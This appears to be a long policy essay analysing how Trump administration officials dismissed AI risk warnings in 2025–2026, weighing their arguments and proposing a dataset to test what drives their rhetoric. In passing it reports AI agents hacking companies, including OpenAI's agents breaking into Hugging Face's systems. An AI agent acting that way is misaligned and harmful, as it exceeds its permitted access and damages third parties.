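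House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a narrower reading of "hoax" on 15 September. He said Trump had meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Johnson is Trump's ally in Congress and does not speak for the executive branch.

This claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't contradict the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance were 12%, humanity would still most likely survive. To disagree with Hubinger, Johnson would have to argue that the chance is much smaller, or that it is too small to justify the measures needed to prevent extinction. Johnson's reading also fits Trump's words poorly. Trump gave no ten-year limit, and he called "all other things bad" part of the hoax,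 although in June he had signed an order to protect the country from AI hacking.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

In the same series of posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's answer is that AI companies are asking for regulation that would help them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering". The argument has four steps:

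1. Obeying safety rules costs a small firm about as much as a large one.
2. Strict rules therefore hurt small firms more and protect large ones from competition.
3. The companies asking for strict rules are large.
4. So they probably want the rules for that reason, and the government should refuse.

If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. In Paris, Vance gave the example of European privacy law, which he said cost smaller firms so much that some companies blocked European users.

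Sacks made a more specific version of the argument after Amodei published new proposals on 30 November 2026. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next one. Sacks replied that big labs could absorb these fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models. He said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

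The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. As VandeHei and Allen note, AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. A law must either exempt these models and miss some of the danger, or cover them and put costs on small firms. Sacks is right that this is a problem, but the wait Amodei proposed would cost the few companies that train frontier models the most.

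Inferring a company's motive from its benefit is also doubtful, because a company may gain from a rule and still sincerely believe it is necessary. And large AI companies have not all pushed for strict rules. Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. A defender of Sacks could reply that a company may fight a state law while supporting a federal law it expects to shape. That could explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic paying for a campaign against Leading the Future.

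Trump's prediction that rules would bankrupt the large labs is also incompatible with Sacks's prediction that rules would protect those labs from competition. Trump may have meant that no executive would ask for ruinous rules, so the executives asking for rules must expect milder ones. That reading is close to Sacks's view, but under it bankruptcy is no longer a reason to reject the rules they are asking for.

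Sacks also complains about delay. In August he attacked a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry polices its brokers. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind the plan. He called the "self" in "self-regulatory" a fig leaf, because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He named it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Delay could be a serious problem even if every lab's motives were pure, since a slow regulator would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. How serious it is depends on how many models need approval and how many examiners there are.

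### Whether a worried lab can stop by itself

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that on 14 September Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Vance made the same point later that week when he compared Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to Victor Frankenstein. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as quoted in Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026).

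The reasoning is that a lab chooses what it trains, so one that believed its next model might kill everyone would not train it. Since the labs keep training models, they either don't believe their own warnings or are acting recklessly. Either way, they could stop now without a new law.

Labs can slow down somewhat on their own. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and waited six weeks before starting to train its next model. It also seems fair to ask more of a company that calls its own product a possible threat to humanity than of one that doesn't.

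The main reply is that stopping alone may do little good. Take two equally capable labs and some invented numbers:

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 10% |
| One stops | 9% |
| Both stop | 1% |

A lab that stops alone gives up its business and lowers the risk by one percentage point, while a law that stops both labs lowers it by nine. So each lab could sincerely want a law and still carry on without one. Amodei draws this conclusion in his November essay, writing that the only way to make every company comply is "to mandate it in law".

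However, Vance's advice would be good if one lab were so far ahead that its withdrawal would lower the risk from 10% to 3%. Any lab can also use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to stay in the race, and by staying it gives them the same excuse. So the disagreement is about how close the labs are to each other and how much the leader's example would influence the rest.

The labs could try to slow down together without a law, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. In September, Amodei suggested that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate. Senator Ted Cruz opposed waiving some of the antitrust rules, telling a hearing, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left, described the companies' plans as "cartelization". A lab that can get neither an agreement with its rivals nor a law can only stop alone, which is the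 least effective of the three options. The September accord helped only partly, because the companies agreed to checks on their models but not to a slower pace.

### Losing the lead to China

The China argument can accept that AI is dangerous, and it is probably the administration's best argument against a slowdown:

1. The country with the most advanced AI will gain great military and economic power.
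2. China will not slow down.
3. If the United States slows down, China will take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast.
5. So the United States should not slow down.

Trump wrote on 14 September that China's president, Xi Jinping, had said the Chinese government would not hold AI back. Stan (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump gave no source for this. Sacks warned in August that China would win if AI companies had to wait years for approval, as makers of drugs and aircraft do.

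Sacks also thinks that pessimism is itself a danger. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he cited Stanford research in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI did more good than harm (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). These figures support his narrower point that a worried public may block data centres and pass state laws that slow American companies, but they can't show which country has better models or whether optimism about AI is justified.

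Whether a slowdown would end the United States' lead depends on the size of the lead and how often companies have to wait. If American labs were nine months ahead and had to wait 90 days before each new generation of models, their lead would be gone after three generations, all else being equal. A single 90-day pause would leave them six months ahead.

But Kratsios said in New Delhi that when competitor nations claim a breakthrough, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". If Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, they will probably slow down too when the Americans do, because copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps them get ahead.

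Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one depends on the danger. If the main worry is what a government might do with AI, it matters a great deal who leads. The Los Angeles Times columnist who ridicules Trump's "hoax" posts accepts this, saying it would be disastrous for the free world if a superintelligence favoured authoritarian rule. The lead matters much less if the worry is that nobody could control the system, since an uncontrollable American system would not protect Americans. A supporter of the race can reply that an American lead gives the country time to solve the problem of control. That holds only if the leading companies use that time to work on the problem, and the argument for speed gives them little reason to.

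The administration's position on China is also in tension with its advice to worried labs. Sacks and Vance are unimpressed when Anthropic says that stopping alone would only help its competitors, but they use the same reasoning when they say that the United States can't stop because China would carry on. The reasoning is sound in both cases if the rivals are close. The difference is that Congress can bind every American lab, whereas the United States and China would have to make an agreement because no legislature can bind them both. Kratsios said the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Vance mocked the idea of a "one world governance structure". Administration officials could consistently oppose a large international agency while accepting a limited deal with China, but to keep using the China argument, they would have to explain why such a deal is impossible.

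### Existing powers and a strong president

Trump has also argued that the country already has the protection it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote. In another post he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Truthout dates that second post to 13 September, while The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* dates it to 14 September.

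This argument's premises are that existing law lets the government stop a dangerous company and that the president will use the law well. If both are true, Congress has little to add.

The first premise is partly right. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic one letter, and the company switched off its two most advanced models. A president can also act much faster than Congress. The Los Angeles Times columnist thinks regulation would take years and that the president has to handle the parts that concern national security. These are good reasons to want a capable president, but they don't make other safeguards unnecessary.

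A president can't respond to a danger that nobody has reported. When Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules, he gave up a regular source of information about what AI companies were training and what their tests had found. Companies may volunteer some of this information, but those with something to hide have the most reason to withhold it.

The second premise depends on Trump personally. His term ends in January 2029, and he hasn't explained what would protect the country if his successor were less capable. His supporters could say that voters can remove a bad president but not an agency's staff or a company's board. But an election may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

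Calling the danger a hoax also seems inconsistent with saying that AI needs a strong president. Trump may have meant that AI takeover is a fantasy but crime and hacking are real, which would be consistent. But he would still not have explained to people who fear losing control of AI how the president would prevent it.

### A licensing agency as a censor

Administration officials have tended to make only part of the censorship argument at a time. In Paris, Vance warned about "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Kratsios said that an obsession with risk gave officials an excuse to centralise power and made it more likely that someone would use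 AI for "tyrannical control".

The overall argument is that a licensing agency will sooner or later become a censor. An agency that can refuse to license a model can also demand changes to it, and because models produce text and images, some of those changes could affect which opinions people see. On this view, officials will be tempted to demand changes that suit them.

The best support for this is that an agency could apply pressure without issuing a formal order. A company that has spent billions on a model and is waiting for approval has a strong reason to please the people who decide. In May 2026, some critics of Trump's own plans for model reviews also worried that his administration would block models it considered "woke" or demand favours, and Platformer thought some of this worry was justified. Republicans can have the same worry about an agency under a Democratic president.

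Vance's main American example supports his argument less well. He complained about image generators that showed George Washington as black, and blamed governments, businesses and nonprofits for pushing social agendas through AI. But no American agency licensed those products, and companies can build political bias into a model without a regulator's help.

Congress could also make censorship harder by limiting what the agency may consider. Examiners can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent without evaluating its answers about the president. A law could list the permitted reasons for refusing a licence, require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. These limits would reduce the danger but probably not remove it, because officials might still interpret a word like "safety" too broadly, and a company might give in to avoid a long delay.

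The censorship argument, if convincing, is also a reason to be wary of relying on a strong president. An official who would abuse a licensing law could also abuse emergency or export powers, which have fewer rules limiting their use. A person could consistently want to limit both kinds of power, or accept a narrow law because it is safer than wide discretion. It is much harder to justify fearing an agency's power to block models while trusting a president to use whatever powers he can find.

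### What a bad motive would prove

Many of the administration's statements are about the people who warn about AI. Sacks suggested on 16 September that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). There is some evidence of organisation. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports, based on an email obtained by the news site Pirate Wires, that a communications firm with close ties to the AI safety movement tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, the day he told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties.

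*Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, adds that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that three AI safety advocates shared the post within 15 minutes. It also reports that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for a group led by one of the three. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

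Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* replies that no fake grassroots campaign could get over 100 million views in a day. Both accounts could be largely right. Coxon may have had help with publicity, and millions of people may then have shared the warning because it frightened them. The email raises a fair question about how candid he was on Fox News. But people can plan publicity for something they sincerely believe, and that planning has no effect on whether AI is dangerous.

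Motives do matter when someone asks to be trusted, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance (odds of 5 to 95) that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a lab then issues a warning.

- **If the lab is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real,** you should double the odds to 10 to 95, which is a chance of about 9.5%.
- **If the lab would issue the same warning either way because it wants favourable rules,** the odds stay at 5 to 95, and you should still think the chance is 5%.

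Exposing the lab's motive therefore removes the reason to worry more, but doesn't give you a reason to worry less than you did before. It also doesn't affect other evidence, such as tests by outsiders or a break-in that the victim can confirm. Coxon's warning was mostly a forecast. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet". Readers can judge his forecast by the evidence and reasoning behind it, without deciding whether they trust him.

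The same applies to people who oppose regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation (Kaloi, *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, 2026). *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the left-leaning watchdog Revolving Door Project, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive AI investments. A marketing agency working for Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Even if all these people were acting for money, small firms might still struggle with the cost of audits, and China might still be a threat.

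Many of the administration's critics, including Wimbish and Dayen, also distrust the labs. Effective altruism has opponents on the left too. Futrelle (2026) argues in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that it has far worse faults than its predictions of AI doom. On the right, The American Conservative says there are good reasons to question a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public, but calls it reckless to dismiss the warnings without considering them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told an audience not to trust anything the heads of AI companies said, but he still wanted AI development to slow down.

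Evan Greer of Fight for the Future distrusts the labs at least as much as Sacks does, but she believes them when they say their technology is dangerous. She wants Congress to regulate them strictly, with advice from independent experts and the communities AI affects most.

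## Does opposition shape what the White House says?

Trump administration officials were dismissing worries about AI before their policy faced much opposition, so opposition is probably not why they started. But it may affect how often they dismiss these worries, how harsh they sound and whom they blame. The opposition has come from Democrats, AI companies, some Republicans and the president's own staff. These groups often acted at different times, so it is possible to compare how the White House reacted to each.

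### Three versions of the claim

The most modest claim is that officials dismiss AI risk more often when opposition grows. To test it, a researcher would have to count all of officials' statements about AI, including those that weren't dismissive. Suppose officials make 10 statements about AI in a quiet week, 3 of them dismissive, and 100 in the week after a frightening incident, 30 of them dismissive. Dismissals rose tenfold, but only because officials said more about AI, since the dismissive share was 30% in both weeks.

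A stronger claim is that officials respond directly to what their opponents say. The evidence would be in the wording of their statements. For example, a post might attack a particular senator's bill, or reject the word "guardrails" just after opponents started using it. A statement that would have made equal sense a year earlier is poor evidence that officials were replying to anyone.

The strongest claim is that officials would have spoken more mildly without the opposition. Nobody can observe what they would have said, so the best substitute is to compare similar events that provoked different amounts of opposition, though the events will always differ in other ways.

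### Other explanations

Trump and his advisers may simply believe that people exaggerate the danger. Platformer describes this view as common among Trump officials when Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the disputes inside the White House. It reports that aides had little luck convincing Trump that AI had significant downsides. If this belief fully explains what officials say about AI risk, they should say much the same things whatever their critics do.

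Industry figures also have unusual access to the president. According to The Jerusalem Post, technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

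But the donors disagree with each other, so access can explain why Trump hears an argument but not which one he accepts. Elon Musk spent over a quarter of a billion dollars to help Trump win, probably most of the $300 million. In September 2026 Musk backed calls for a slowdown, but Trump still called the danger a hoax. Rugaber and colleagues report that at the White House lunch later that month, Musk sat on Trump's left and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who plays down the risk of runaway AI, sat on his right.

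A third possibility is that Trump is protecting the stock market and the economy. Technology investment accounted for more than a third of American growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to an ING report cited in Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026). Trump also has his own money at stake. The New Republic reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars of share purchases in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. A president in this position would want to contradict anyone who called for a halt, whatever their party.

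Competition with China is the reason Trump and Sacks give most often. They may well mean it, but the administration hasn't always put that competition first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then. Officials might believe that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American ones, but approving the sales is still odd for a government that treats any lost ground as a disaster.

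Finally, Trump calls many unwelcome stories hoaxes. He has used the word for worries about the cost of living, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*, and in May 2026 he mocked "Dumocrats" for their climate predictions (Associated Press, 2026). If this is only a habit, he may have called the AI warnings a hoax without thinking much about AI.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026 just after a private phone call from Sacks, and said publicly that he feared losing the lead over China. Sacks may have had Trump's attention because of his position and then persuaded him with the argument about China.

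### The episodes in order

| Date | Who applied pressure | What the White House said | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | No obvious group at home | Vance mocks "hand-wringing about safety" | Had already revoked Biden's order |
| April–June 2026 | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross for oversight; Sacks against | Some officials favour reviews; Trump worries about China | Trump drops one order, then signs a weaker one |
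| July–August 2026 | Wyden, Casar and Bannon, after AI agents hack companies | Trump says he is looking at controls | Trump declines to set up an industry regulator |
| 31 August | Opponents of data centres | Places that refuse them will end up "backwards and poor" | Nothing new |
| 8–9 September | Coxon and Hubinger | No prominent reply | Nothing new |
| 10–11 September | Obama and Clinton | No prominent reply | Nothing new |
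| 12–13 September | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Trump blames "negative forces" | Nothing new |
| 14 September | The same people, and members of both parties in Congress | Trump calls the danger a hoax and blames Democrats | Nothing new |
| 16 September | House Democrats, who had planned a meeting for the day before | Sacks says existing laws largely suffice | Nothing new |
| 19 September | The same groups | Trump blames Democrats again | Promises an "AI Force" and an AI czar |
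| 29 September | AI executives, at the White House | Trump says he will "never stifle" AI | Signs the accord |
| 4 October | Campaigners in the midterms | Trump says America must keep its lead | Sets up the "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 5–7 November | Democrats, after winning Congress | Trump blames them for falling shares; Sacks predicts censorship | Sets up a Justice Department task force on AI crime |
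| 3 December | Democrats preparing AI bills | The task force leaders announce deadlines | Agrees dates for carrying out the accord |

### From Paris to the summer of 2026

Vance gave the Paris speech three weeks after taking office, months before the Senate's fight over state AI laws and more than a year before the hacking incidents. The timing is good evidence that the administration's attitude came before both. But the administration took office with a Democratic policy to oppose, Biden's AI order, which the Republican platform had attacked in 2024.

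In the spring of 2026 the White House became less dismissive of AI risk because some of its staff were frightened. A senior official told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's Mythos model was a "red flashing light", and officials held calls around the clock for days. Platformer reports that the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could wreak havoc on the banks. Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny.

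A White House team had spent months negotiating an order on government reviews of AI models when Sacks got Trump to drop it in May. Wiles told others that Sacks had done it in a last-minute call. Wiles and Bessent were surprised and unhappy, and they urged Trump to sign the slimmer version that became the June order. In the following months they met other officials almost daily to discuss possible guardrails.

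Democrats hardly appear in this account. The people who moved Trump in either direction were his aides and industry figures, and the aides were responding to a model that could help hackers. The article relies on unnamed people, some of whom were evidently annoyed with Sacks, so it may be too favorable to Wiles and Bessent. It is still the most direct evidence available on how these decisions happened, and it supports access as an explanation for policy much more than it supports opposition from the other party.

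Events in the summer don't fit well with the claim that criticism leads the White House to dismiss AI risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Senator Ron Wyden called Trump "AWOL", and Representative Greg Casar said Trump was "asleep at the wheel". Steve Bannon, on the right, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and White House staff. Yet the White House said only that it was monitoring the situation, and Trump said he was looking at controls on AI, according to The Jerusalem Post.

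Trump sounded open to AI controls in public over the summer, but industry figures privately talked him out of one. In August Demis Hassabis was asking officials to support the industry-funded regulator that Sacks opposed. Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each raised concerns with Trump about the plan. They worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to the regulator, and that frustrated some of his staff.

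Trump was much less conciliatory about data centres. In a post on 31 August he argued that they would make communities "successful and rich", according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'* (Herrington, 2026) reports that, in the same defence, he wrote that those who killed the "Golden Goose" would have only themselves to blame. This was about a week before the extinction warnings began, so some of the anger in his September posts predated those warnings and was about data centres.

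### September 2026, day by day

CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, published his warning on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at the company, publicly agreed with him the next day. On Thursday 10 September, Barack Obama said at a fundraiser that Democrats should put AI at the centre of their agenda. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that on Friday Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington, and proposed a commission on it.

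Over the weekend Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. On Sunday 13 September, while visiting Ireland, Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for bringing up things that wouldn't happen. Basu found it unclear whom Trump meant, since the calls to slow down were coming from the heads of America's best-known AI companies.

In his posts on Monday, Trump also attacked Amodei, leakers, climate campaigners, "Traitors" and Democrats, and wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. He wrote that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. Hours later, he phoned a live recording of Sacks's podcast. Huang, who was on stage, put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

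The call came after the posts, so this apparent example of industry access can't have caused them, but earlier conversations might have. The posts may also have been meant to calm investors, because share prices had wobbled as the lab leaders talked about slowing down. All the main explanations predict a dismissal on 14 September, so the events of that day provide little evidence for one over another.

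The following two weeks provide more useful evidence. On 16 September Sacks said at a Politico event that the starting point should be "the regulations that we already have", according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). Three days later Trump also wrote that the existing justice system could deal with anything bad, but he now promised a new AI Force, modelled on the Space Force of his first term, and an AI czar to replace Sacks. ABC News could not tell what the force would do, and noted that creating another branch of the military would require an act of Congress.

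On the morning of 29 September, Trump was still promising that he would never "stifle" the technology or support guardrails. A few hours later, he and the company leaders announced the accord, which has voluntary guardrails, at a meeting that Speaker Johnson had helped arrange. Over these two weeks, pressure seems to have changed what Trump was willing to sign more than how he talked about the danger.

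Even this change was partly for show. Trump set up the force on 4 October under a new name, the Super Intelligence Force, with the stated purpose of keeping America in the lead. According to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, with three other officials. It is a task force for coordinating federal agencies, so it bears little resemblance to the Space Force.

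### The date of the "Radical Left" post

In at least two posts, Trump blamed "Radical Left" Democrats for the warnings about AI. The earliest one that news reports clearly date is from Monday 14 September. NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports that it appeared about 20 minutes after the post in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster". He listed other supposed hoaxes and wrote, "These are all Radical Left Dumocrats". The Daily Beast also dates his attack on Democrats over the "AI hoax" to that Monday.

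Trump's longer and more widely reported post is from Saturday 19 September. Earle (2026), in *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*, quotes him as writing that hoaxes "all generated by the Radical Left Dumocrats" now included the destruction of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* also reports that he attributed the hoaxes to Democrats.

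Trump's first post blaming Democrats came the day before House Democrats were due to meet about AI. Democrats became more active over the next five days, so the post of 19 September, read alone, could suggest that he blamed them only after they had organised a response in Congress. Some Democratic opposition did come before the first post. Obama and Clinton had spoken, and Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence had been public since about 3 September. But most of this opposition was only a few days old, and the louder warnings that week came from the AI companies.

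### Why blame a party for an industry's warnings?

The simplest answer is that Trump blames Democrats for most things. Mediaite's *Trump Unleashes His Labor Day Message to All* reports that on 7 September, the day before Coxon's warning, he wished a happy Labor Day to the "Radical Left Lunatics, Communists, and Dumocrats" he accused of trying to destroy the country. Gizmodo quotes another post complaining that "Radical Left Dumocrats" criticised him over his stock dealings. He uses the label on so many subjects that it is weak evidence he was answering anything Democrats had said about AI.

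He also seems to regard the extinction warnings and the campaigns against data centres as one movement. In a post that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints, he wrote that the people who predict AI will destroy the world are the same people who call data centres bad for a neighbourhood. On 19 September he described the "crazed Data Center attack" as an early stage of an attack on AI itself. Democrats were campaigning against data centres, so his blaming Democrats is easier to understand if he meant that opposition.

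The hoax claim was still inaccurate. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centres to power AI. Governor Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had said the data centre companies dug their own grave. On AI risk, Thune was working with Democrats, and Rogers said Amodei's letter had convinced him to support a slowdown.

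Whatever Trump intended, blaming Democrats was politically useful seven weeks before an election. It gave Republicans who were worried about AI a clear party cue that this was the other side's concern. It also let him avoid a quarrel with some of his supporters in the industry. In the posts that news outlets quoted at length, he attacks Amodei, whose company was already in dispute with the government, but not Musk, who had asked for much the same thing.

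Trump responded more to the companies than to Democrats. He put "guardrails" in quotation marks and asked why the leaders of an industry would ever call for regulation. He did not address Clinton's commission or Obama's request for a public conversation about AI. Sacks gave the clearest reply to Democrats. After the 19 September post, he said Trump was refusing the "pause" that Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were demanding, Financial Express reports. Amodei and Altman had also asked for a slower pace, but Sacks cited the two progressive senators instead, which made a dispute with the industry sound like one with the left.

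### Since the midterms

The election of 3 November gave Democrats far more power over AI policy than any speech or bill had. If opposition makes dismissals of AI risk more frequent, November should have produced many, but the posts that drew the most attention were about wealth. Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and wrote that only "foolish leadership" would turn down the wealth it would bring, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. In that post he rejected his opponents' policy but didn't deny that AI was dangerous.

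He also blamed the election for a steep fall in share prices. "Remember, it wasn't Republicans, it was Dumocrats," he wrote, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. This fits the stock-market explanation, but fits equally well with a president who blames Democrats for bad news. The two are hard to separate here because investors did worry that a Democratic Congress would slow AI down.

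Sacks probably came closer than any other adviser to answering what Democrats say. On a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI, require it to approve frontier models, and end up with "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). His description resembles the agency that Abdul El-Sayed had proposed in Michigan. But Sacks was applying an existing argument to Democrats, since Vance had raised the same fear in Paris 21 months earlier.

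The administration has had little need to change its policy. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the election does not rescind any of Trump's AI orders or dissolve the task force that sues states. Officials have also carried on with the accord. On 3 December the leaders of the AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for its four main goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The administration would have little reason to set a date for safety audits if it believed its own "hoax" posts literally.

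### Dismissals as a cause of opposition

What the White House says may also shape the opposition. When a president calls a common fear a hoax, he gives the other party something to campaign against, and El-Sayed was one of the candidates who used Trump's statements on AI. Some Republican donors quickly saw a danger. "While AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," one told Politico, according to The Daily Beast. Another feared that voters who felt ignored would turn to the Democrats. A third disagreed, saying that voters weren't thinking about AI beyond data centres and that the price of diesel was what was hurting Republicans.

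Obama and Clinton gave their speeches before Trump's September posts, so the posts can't have caused them. The posts could have encouraged later criticism, but Democrats had plenty of other things to criticize. In August, Casar complained about a voluntary review that nobody had seen. Ted Lieu accused Trump and Republicans in Congress of a "conscious decision" to "let the AI industry run wild". Both men were attacking what the administration had done or failed to do, and they could have said the same about a president who spoke politely about AI risk.

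If Trump and Democrats do influence each other, a simple comparison would mislead, because a month with many dismissals and many Democratic attacks would look the same no matter who was responding to whom. Only the order of events within the month could help, and it would not if both sides were reacting to the same incident.

### A dataset that could decide

A researcher could settle much of this by collecting every public statement about AI from the president, vice president, White House staff, advisers and agencies since 20 January 2025. The collection would have to include the enthusiastic and the dull statements, since otherwise nobody could calculate the share that dismiss a risk. For each statement, the researcher would record:

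- the exact time, the speaker, and where the statement appeared
- the danger it was about, such as extinction, hacking, lost jobs or data centres
- whether it denied the danger, rejected a remedy or questioned someone's motives
- whom it blamed, if anyone
- whether it accepted any danger or promised any action

Trump's post of 19 September would count as denying one danger, questioning motives and blaming Democrats, but also as promising action, because he said the government would be "looking for BAD". A researcher who could choose only "dismissive" or "not dismissive" would have to ignore either the dismissal or the promise. Two people should code each statement separately, without seeing the date or knowing which explanation the project favours, and report how often they agree.

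A second list would record the possible causes, with Democratic speeches and bills kept separate from warnings by AI companies. It would also include hacking incidents, daily prices of AI shares, Chinese announcements and, where known, the president's meetings and calls with executives. The explanations then lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Reply to Democrats | A larger share of dismissals after Democratic bills and speeches, even with no incident or industry warning |
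| Reply to AI companies | A larger share after industry warnings, whether or not Democrats react |
| Conviction | Roughly the same share throughout |
| Access | Changes soon after contact with particular executives, in language like theirs |
| Stock market | More dismissals when AI shares fall, including for reasons unrelated to politics |
| Competition with China | More dismissals around Chinese advances and summits |
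| Habit of alleging hoaxes | The same rate of "hoax" and party blame as for other unwelcome stories |

To test whether Trump blames Democrats out of habit, a researcher would need a sample of his posts on other subjects. If he blames Democrats in 40% of his posts about any unwelcome story and in 40% of those about AI warnings, he isn't treating AI differently. If the AI figure rose from 10% before September 2026 to 60% afterwards, while the figure for other subjects stayed at 40%, habit would be a poor explanation.

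The left-leaning watchdog Media Matters has tried part of this. Its review, *On Truth Social, Trump gives official announcements and shares AI slop*, sorted a month of Trump's posts into categories such as announcements, shared articles and attacks on critics. One month of one person's posts is too little to compare with changes in opposition. The researcher should also take each post from the account itself. *No, Donald Trump didn’t post that ‘only criminals carry guns’* (Briceño, 2026) describes a convincing fake that circulated online in January 2026, and news reports disagree about whether Trump wrote the real "foolish leadership" post on a Thursday or a Friday.

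Trump's several posts on 14 September are also not independent of each other, so counting them separately could let a single angry day outweigh months of calm. It would be safer to treat each day as one observation and then check whether the result holds when that week is left out.

The next Congress will provide a better test than September did. Democratic committee chairs will take over in January 2027 and announce AI hearings in advance, and the hearing dates will usually have little to do with share prices or hacking incidents at the time. If officials are regularly more dismissive of AI risk around those dates than in the weeks between, Democratic opposition is much more likely to be a cause.

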